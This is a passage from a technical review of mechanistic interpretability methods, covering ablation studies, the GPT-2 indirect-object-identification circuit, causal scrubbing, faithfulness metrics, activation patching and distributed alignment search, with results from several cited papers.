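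Most of the circuits passed this test, with Boolean logic the main exception. Li and Subramani then compared the damage to each task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another, so removing another task's circuit did about as much damage, on average, as removing the task's own. For circuits of neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

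The main reason is that the larger circuits consist mostly of the same components. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLPs. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

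The neuron circuits are more specific to their task but describe it less well. Typically, under 5% of the neurons that mattered for a given prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with about 80 to 90% of the heads and MLPs. Some heads and MLPs are also specific to a task. When Li and Subramani removed only those that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

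Better methods of finding circuits might produce more specific ones, since the two methods both rely on fast approximations and give different results. The models may also really use the same machinery for many tasks, in which case the circuits are accurate and the mistake is to name each one after a single task. Either way, a team that tested only for necessity would not have noticed the problem. The choice of replacement value doesn't seem to explain the lack of specificity, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

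### A coding error and five heads in GPT-2

Ablation code sometimes removes the wrong thing. Each attention layer in GPT-2 computes the outputs of its 12 heads separately and joins them end to end in one list. It then multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate one head, a programmer must set that head's section of the list to zero before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program and found that it zeroed a section of the same length after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

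Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task. GPT-2 small sees four random words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the two versions' measurements had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty program ran without error messages and produced a plausible ranking, so nothing in its output would have alerted the researcher. This single case doesn't show how common the mistake is in published work.

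Huang also shows that measuring accuracy can miss an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small scored 0% on a set of simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, and at that level an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can change in both cases.

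With the correct code and this measure, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting the right word's probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

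The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. About 8% of random sets did at least as well as the chosen heads by this measure, and this rose to 27% in a larger rerun with 500 prompts per task. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, passed the same test with its own five heads. Addition may be a poor control, since GPT-2 small cannot add.

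Three of the five heads cannot be induction heads, even though the copying task is a simple case of the repeated sequences that induction heads help to continue. These three are in the first layer, where no earlier head could have supplied the information that an induction head needs. Huang makes no claim about what the five heads compute, and notes that zero ablation may itself account for part of the effect.

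### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers can't check an ablation study of a language model against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

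In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these 385 transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

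Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. A supposed Donkey Kong transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and Donkey Kong happened to be the only one of the three games that needed that circuit while starting up. A fourth game might well have needed it too.

The experiment had perfect access, exact repetition and a specificity test, but the obvious interpretation was still wrong. The causal claim was true, since the processor couldn't start Donkey Kong without that transistor. The mistake was to infer that the transistor's function was specific to that game. Similarly, whether a component of a language model appears specific to one task depends on which other tasks the researcher thought to test.

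How far the comparison holds is less clear. Jonas and Kording say lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They chose not to write custom programs for the chip because neuroscientists have no equivalent for a brain. Language-model researchers can come closer to this by writing thousands of prompts that differ in one detail. But McGrath's team found compensation in language models that the chip did not show, which makes the models harder to study in that respect.

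### Which conclusions survive

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this research and defend ablation as stronger evidence than attention maps or correlations. They point to studies from 2019 in which removing the heads with the largest attention weights often did less harm than removing others, and some less prominent heads proved essential. This defence is slightly circular because it uses ablation to measure importance. A better reason to prefer ablation is that a head's activity may accompany a behaviour only because both depend on the prompt, and changing the head while keeping the prompt the same rules that out. The objections above don't justify going back to observation alone, and researchers discovered most of these problems by running more careful ablations.

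Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that testing heads one at a time assumes that the heads' effects are independent. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, even if removing both may severely harm the model's performance. Researchers can test pairs, but GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more.

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, information that a probe can decode, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. If the code is correct, a drop in performance after ablating a component establishes an intervention effect for the prompts and replacement value tested. Comparing this drop with the drops from ablating matched random components on new prompts shows whether the effect is larger than ablating an arbitrary component would produce.

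To claim that a component contributes specifically to one task, researchers need to show that it matters much less to a good range of other tasks, preferably using more than one replacement value. On the tasks Li and Subramani tested, their neuron circuits mostly meet this standard, but their circuits of heads and MLPs mostly do not. The microprocessor example shows why even a specific effect doesn't establish a mechanistic role. For that, researchers have to find out what information the component receives and what it does with it.

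Finding no effect supports the weakest conclusion, because the head may do nothing, later layers may have compensated for its removal, or the measure may have been unable to register a change. McGrath and colleagues could distinguish these explanations only because they also recorded what every later layer did during the ablated run.

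## Isolating a circuit and testing whether it is enough

In circuit isolation, researchers ablate everything except the circuit. The choice of replacement value matters even more than in ordinary ablation, because they replace most of the network's activations at once.

The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They proposed several criteria for judging it, and other researchers have since retested it. It does well on some tests and badly on others.

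### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which in this example is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

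A simple algorithm for the task is to list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This technique replaces what a head sends to particular later components with what the head would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If this sharply lowered the logit difference, they examined the head and then looked for earlier heads that influenced it.

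| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
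| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name to the output if the name movers stop working |

Besides ablating these heads, Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three name movers would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had weaker evidence for some other classes of head. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

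Surprisingly, when the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit. The name movers are barely necessary by the usual ablation test, although they do most of the copying in the intact model.

### What the 87% measures

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it. Write *F*(*M*) for the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) for the average when only the circuit's heads work normally. They reported a gap of 0.46 between the two, so *F*(*C*) is 3.10. As a fraction,

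faithfulness = *F*(*C*) ÷ *F*(*M*) = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 0.87

This is the 87% that later papers set out to reproduce or challenge.

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over prompts that used the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average loses the information about which names are present and which one is repeated, but the ablated heads still contribute whatever these prompts have in common, including the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. They preferred this to zero ablation, which gave noisy results.

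They also left all the MLPs working. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore not sufficient on their own. They recover 87% of the logit difference with every MLP working and every other head's output replaced by an average.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can score 100% for faithfulness and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can perform the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them will see perfect performance when testing it in isolation.

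Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness. The circuit should match the model both when it is intact and when the same heads are missing from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, this difference should be small:

incompleteness = | *F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*) |

In the example with two sub-circuits, let *K* be the entire sub-circuit that the researcher found. Removing *K* leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still has the other sub-circuit, so the difference is large.

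Nobody can check every set of heads *K*, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried removing random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the full model. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to *K* one at a time, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the full model very differently. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

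The third criterion, minimality, tests whether the circuit includes unnecessary components. Each head in the circuit has to make a difference after the researcher has removed some other set of heads. The researcher removes the other heads first because backup heads do little until the main heads are gone. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold, especially since the researcher can choose a different set to remove for each head. The result can also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit can fail this criterion and then pass once someone splits its components into smaller parts, even though smaller parts offer more chances to find something useless.

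Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, or about 97% faithfulness. It is the better circuit by that criterion alone, perhaps because it lacks the heads that push against the right answer. But tests using random sets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. The worst-case search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

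Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. On these prompts the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This test needs no ablation, so it does not depend on a choice of replacement values. However, they concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

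### Causal scrubbing

Isolating a circuit tests whether researchers have found the right components, but not whether they are right about what those components do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter test of both. The IOI study inspired the method, and most of Wang's team worked at Redwood.

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis as a small diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, all these replacements should be harmless:

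- Replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.
- Replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both cases.
- Let A see the second and third numbers from some other input, since it should use only the first.

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as possible in a single run. It works backwards from the output to the input, choosing at random each time from the inputs that are interchangeable under the hypothesis. Ordinary isolation would replace only C, but causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of the parts that are supposed to matter. If the researcher has described the roles of those parts correctly, the model should maintain its performance.

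Redwood Research used activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages because saying that a component doesn't matter usually means it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it. An activation from a random input is the kind of value the later layers normally receive, but it has no connection to the right answer for the current input.

The team first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They measured how much of the model's performance remained, with 0% set at the performance expected if the labels were shuffled. A hypothesis about which three heads inform the output and what each one checks recovered 93%. When they added claims about how the heads compute these checks, the figure fell to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

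They then tested the standard two-head account of induction in a two-layer model, using web text on which induction was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of the performance. They raised this to 86% by letting the induction head match three tokens in a row instead of one and by letting information arrive by more routes. So the standard account had the right heads but missed much of the information they use. The 86% also needs some caution, because allowing more routes means making fewer replacements. A hypothesis in which every part of the model matters would allow no replacements, so it would recover 100% without explaining anything.

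Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. If a hypothesis leaves out heads that suppress the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing disrupts those heads and may make the hypothesis look better than it is. There is also no obvious threshold for passing. Redwood permitted only swaps between inputs that were exactly equivalent under the hypothesis, yet accepted hypotheses that lost some performance, and described this as an inconsistency in the approach.

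### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the 87% depends on the details of the experiment by varying them. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including how finely to divide the network, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

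Researchers can ablate either whole components or the connections between them. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can change what one head receives from another without changing what the other heads receive. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of particular connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. This left every connection among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including ones they had not proposed. For example, the previous token heads could still send information directly to the name movers.

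Miller and colleagues ablated everything except the proposed connections. The logit difference rose to nearly 150% of the full model's. A score above 100% is not an improvement, because a faithful circuit should copy the model and this one prefers the right name much more strongly. Other changes also moved the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Higher, close to 150% |
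| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of the ones the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Higher |

The last change is to how results are averaged across prompts, and it requires no new experiment. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

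The scores also varied greatly from prompt to prompt, with some above 10,000%. Such extreme values can arise when the full model's logit difference, which the calculation divides by, is close to zero. But even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by searching for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the model's. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions both failed to behave like the model even on some ordinary prompts from their tasks.

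Miller's team also retested the Python circuit, and described the results in a LessWrong post also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it got 58% of prompts right, compared with 56% for the full model. The score fell sharply when Miller's team restricted the circuit to the token positions the discoverers had specified. A third circuit, which identifies the sport an athlete plays, scored zero when the team used activations from other prompts as replacements instead of averages. An activation from a prompt about another sport pushes the model towards that sport, while an average favours none. The original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute their study. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of replacement.

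### When the ablation sets the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether only one of these scores can be right, and whether knowing the network better would show which. They used two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a network's weights, so that every step is known in advance.

One of the programs reads a string and reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It uses one connection only to get the position of each character, which is the same for every string. If a researcher replaces the connection's activation with one from another string, nothing changes, so the connection is not part of the circuit. If the researcher replaces it with zero, the position is lost and the program fails, so the connection is part of the circuit. Both answers are correct, even though researchers know exactly how the program works.

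Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier used the two models to test three algorithms that find circuits automatically. They counted a connection as correct if the model needed it under zero ablation, but the algorithms ablated connections by substituting activations from other prompts. Because of this mismatch, all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to run the algorithms and to decide which connections were correct, all three scored perfectly.

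They concluded that the prompts and the choice of ablation together define the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything needed to complete the sentence, including whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name. If researchers instead replace activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name.

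A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that "if you ask the question clearly enough, there's a correct kind of ablation", and that someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Miller's team agreed and said they had meant the same thing by "the ablation determines the task".

They agreed less on the details. The commenter doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The team replied that an activation from a single prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The commenter had in fact meant repeating the run with many different prompts and averaging the results. The team also accepted a comment that "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless one specifies the text being averaged over. An average over general web text, for instance, would not carry the information that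 a name should come next.

The agreement in this exchange gives researchers no reason to prefer one ablation over another until they have stated their question precisely. The variety among the seven earlier studies suggests that the researchers either had different questions or had not settled on one. Some choices are less open. Miller and colleagues insist that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections at certain token positions should test those connections at those positions. By that standard, the 87% comes from a looser test than the IOI circuit requires.

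### Pass marks, sampling error and ties

Even with a fixed procedure, someone has to decide what score is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with statistical hypothesis tests. The tests cover how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

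Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits hard-coded into a network matched the ideal, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria only "to varying degrees". The hard-coded circuits serve as a control by showing that a real circuit can do well on these tests. The mixed results for the discovered circuits could mean that researchers have described them imperfectly, or that trained networks do not divide neatly into circuits, in which case no description of this kind would do much better.

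A faithfulness score is also an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and papers usually report it as a single figure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends treating it like the result of an opinion poll. For a score between 0 and 1 that a researcher averages over *n* randomly chosen tests, the margin of error is at most

√( ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n* )

where *δ* is the risk of error that the researcher will accept. With *δ* at 5%, the margin is 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.04 for 1,000. A score of 0.87 from 100 tests is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.73. The formula doesn't apply directly to the IOI circuit's 87%, because a ratio of logit differences can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Asiaee caps each recovery score at 0 and 1, which makes the statistics work but also hides the very high and very low values that worried Miller's team.

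This margin holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. In practice, researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee offers margins that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version is much wider, about 0.09 after 1,000 tests, but a more efficient one needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests. On circuits for the IOI task, these margins certified some claims of high fidelity and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

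Asiaee's margins measure only sampling error. With enough prompts, a researcher could get precise scores of 87% with one ablation and 150% with another. The method does require the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the score averages over, so readers can at least see what it measures.

The procedure for extracting a circuit is another source of variation. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They kept the rules of proof fixed and randomised names and irrelevant premises to make any differences between circuits easier to trace. They then asked whether an ordinary version of a model shared a circuit with a version in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero.

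Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model and found high overlap. But many heads had tied scores, and their program always broke ties in the same way. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. Much of the apparent agreement in the first comparison came from the tie-breaking rule, so the high overlap alone is not good evidence that the models use the same mechanism.

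Other findings held up better. Sheng and Fu identified components that were in the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the single-rule proofs, which is evidence that the components are both necessary for combining rules and specific to that task.

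### Circuits in networks trained to be sparse

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has so many connections that circuits are hard to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by starting with ordinary networks and forcing more and more of the weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

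The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, fixing every other component at its average activation. The components were individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller than attention heads. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections, few enough for them to explain each one.

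These circuits passed both of the field's supposed core tests. They did the tasks with everything else ablated, and performance collapsed when the team ablated only the circuits. The isolation test was also more demanding than Wang's in one respect, because Gao and colleagues averaged activations over the general training data instead of over prompts resembling the task. The replaced components therefore carried less information about what kind of answer to expect.

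The team then used one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did make errors on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were both necessary and sufficient by the usual tests, but they did not consider this evidence conclusive. They wrote that mean ablation "is not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

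A replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests that the original researchers were right to be cautious. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirms that sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, but it also tests the search algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 components that got over 95% of these right, compared with about 10 components needed for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". As with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, success on a meaningless task means the method may be creating part of what it appears to find, because choosing which of thousands of components to ablate is itself a way of training the network.

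Some circuits for sensible tasks were misleading too. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with two people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second person's sex and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people were of the same sex. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 produced circuits that performed well enough on the original sentences to count. Many of those circuits got the same-sex sentences almost entirely wrong.

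These results apply less directly to OpenAI's own circuits because the replication used different tasks and mostly zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits. Its author thinks mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, but with around 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The author blames the search algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

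One commenter, who had seen similar problems in other work, suggested that with so many components to choose from, a search can remove several important ones whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them, so that the search cannot rely on one combination that cancels out. The replication's author also wants a better measure of faithfulness, and describes ideas like causal scrubbing as "on the right track but possibly too strict".

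## Activation patching, causal abstraction and rival explanations

Ablation and circuit isolation can show that a behaviour depends on certain components, but they reveal little about what information those components carry. Researchers investigate this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. If the activation carries a landmark's location, the model should give that location when asked about a different landmark in the second run. Lincroft and colleagues made Llama place the Colosseum in Paris this way. Patching allows a more specific prediction than ablation because the researcher expects a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

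### Two directions of patching

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two procedures. Noising, which is the same operation as counterfactual ablation, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

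One might expect the two procedures to give the same answer, but they often don't. Suppose a component has two inputs, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Either gate therefore outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone gives:

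| Patch | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted A into the clean run (noising) | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes |
| Clean A into the corrupted run (denoising) | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns |

Patching B alone gives the same results. A researcher who uses only noising will miss both inputs of an OR gate, and one who uses only denoising will miss both inputs of an AND gate. Real transformers contain both arrangements. When one head depends on another's output, the pair behaves like an AND gate. A head and its backup behave like an OR gate, which is why ablating GPT-2's name movers did so little damage.

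Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. This is weaker than the sufficiency tested by isolating a circuit. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer, but the neuron could not have produced that activation if the head had not copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words.

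Noising and denoising are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, matches them correctly to AND and OR gates in its text but swaps them in a figure caption. Heimersheim and Nanda write "denoising" where they must mean "noising" in their own account of the OR gate. When a study uses patching to call a component "necessary" or "sufficient", readers should check which activations the researchers copied, and into which run.

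The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that handle the landmark. If the second prompt is an Italian translation of the first, patching finds components that handle the language. Neither pair would reveal a component that makes the model predict a place name, because a place name comes next in every prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences when searching for components. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to respond to.

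### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can also test a complete hypothesis about the steps a network follows. They write a small algorithm and match each of its variables to some of the network's activations. Then they make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

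Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. We hypothesize that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that a certain group of neurons holds *S*. We test this on a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 7).

- In the algorithm, *S* is 9 on the source input. Putting this value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12.
- In the network, we copy the neurons' activations from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 12.
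- If the neurons actually hold *b* + *c*, the copied value is 12 and the network will answer 1 + 12 = 13.

Without the swap, the network answers 6 whichever pair it adds first, so no amount of ordinary testing would distinguish the two hypotheses. Some swaps don't distinguish them either. With (4, 5, 6) as the source input, both hypotheses predict 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate

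interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree ÷ all swaps tried

If they agree on 92 of 100 swaps, IIA is 92%.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the formal theory and an example with a known answer. The task is to say whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set a small network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, using a separate group of neurons for each pair. With three shapes and four positions there are only 81 inputs, so a program could check every swap, and the network and the algorithm always agreed. Researchers can't try every swap on a language model, so they estimate IIA from a sample.

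Geiger and colleagues also describe patching, ablation, causal scrubbing and several other methods in terms of this theory. This gives researchers a common language for stating a hypothesis, but they still have to decide which algorithm to propose and how high an IIA to require.

A trained network is harder to test than a handmade one because it may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations holds the variable we want to swap, and their difference holds something else. The activations are (3, 1) on the base input and (4, 6) on the source input. Copying either neuron would change both the sum and the difference. We can instead replace the base sum of 4 with the source sum of 10 and keep the base difference of 2, which gives (6, 4). In general, to patch along a direction **v** of length 1,

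new activation = base activation + (source projection − base projection) × **v**

where a projection is the amount of an activation that lies along **v**. In the example, **v** is (1, 1) ÷ √2.

Researchers don't know the right directions in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes how DAS learns a rotation of the activations that maximizes IIA for swaps along some of the rotated axes. The original method requires researchers to choose how many axes each variable gets, and a later version, Boundless DAS, learns this too. When Geiger's team trained the shape-comparing network instead of setting its weights by hand, the weights did not reveal how it worked, but DAS found a rotation under which it followed the algorithm.

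### The dispute over dormant pathways

DAS looks for any direction that has the desired effect, which may not be a direction that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the difference with a network of three hidden neurons that simply returns its input *x*:

hidden activations = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

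The first neuron, *h*₁, varies with the input, but nothing reads it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The activation of *h*₂ would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

| Patched | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
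| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching *h*₃, even though it combines the two neurons that have no effect when patched alone. The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 5 in the source run and 1 in the base run, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron. The change to *h*₁ doesn't affect the output, but the change to *h*₂ raises it by 4. The patch therefore works through a route that the network never uses, but a researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

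Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers mostly by signalling, through the residual stream, whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name.

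| Patched | Drop in logit difference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

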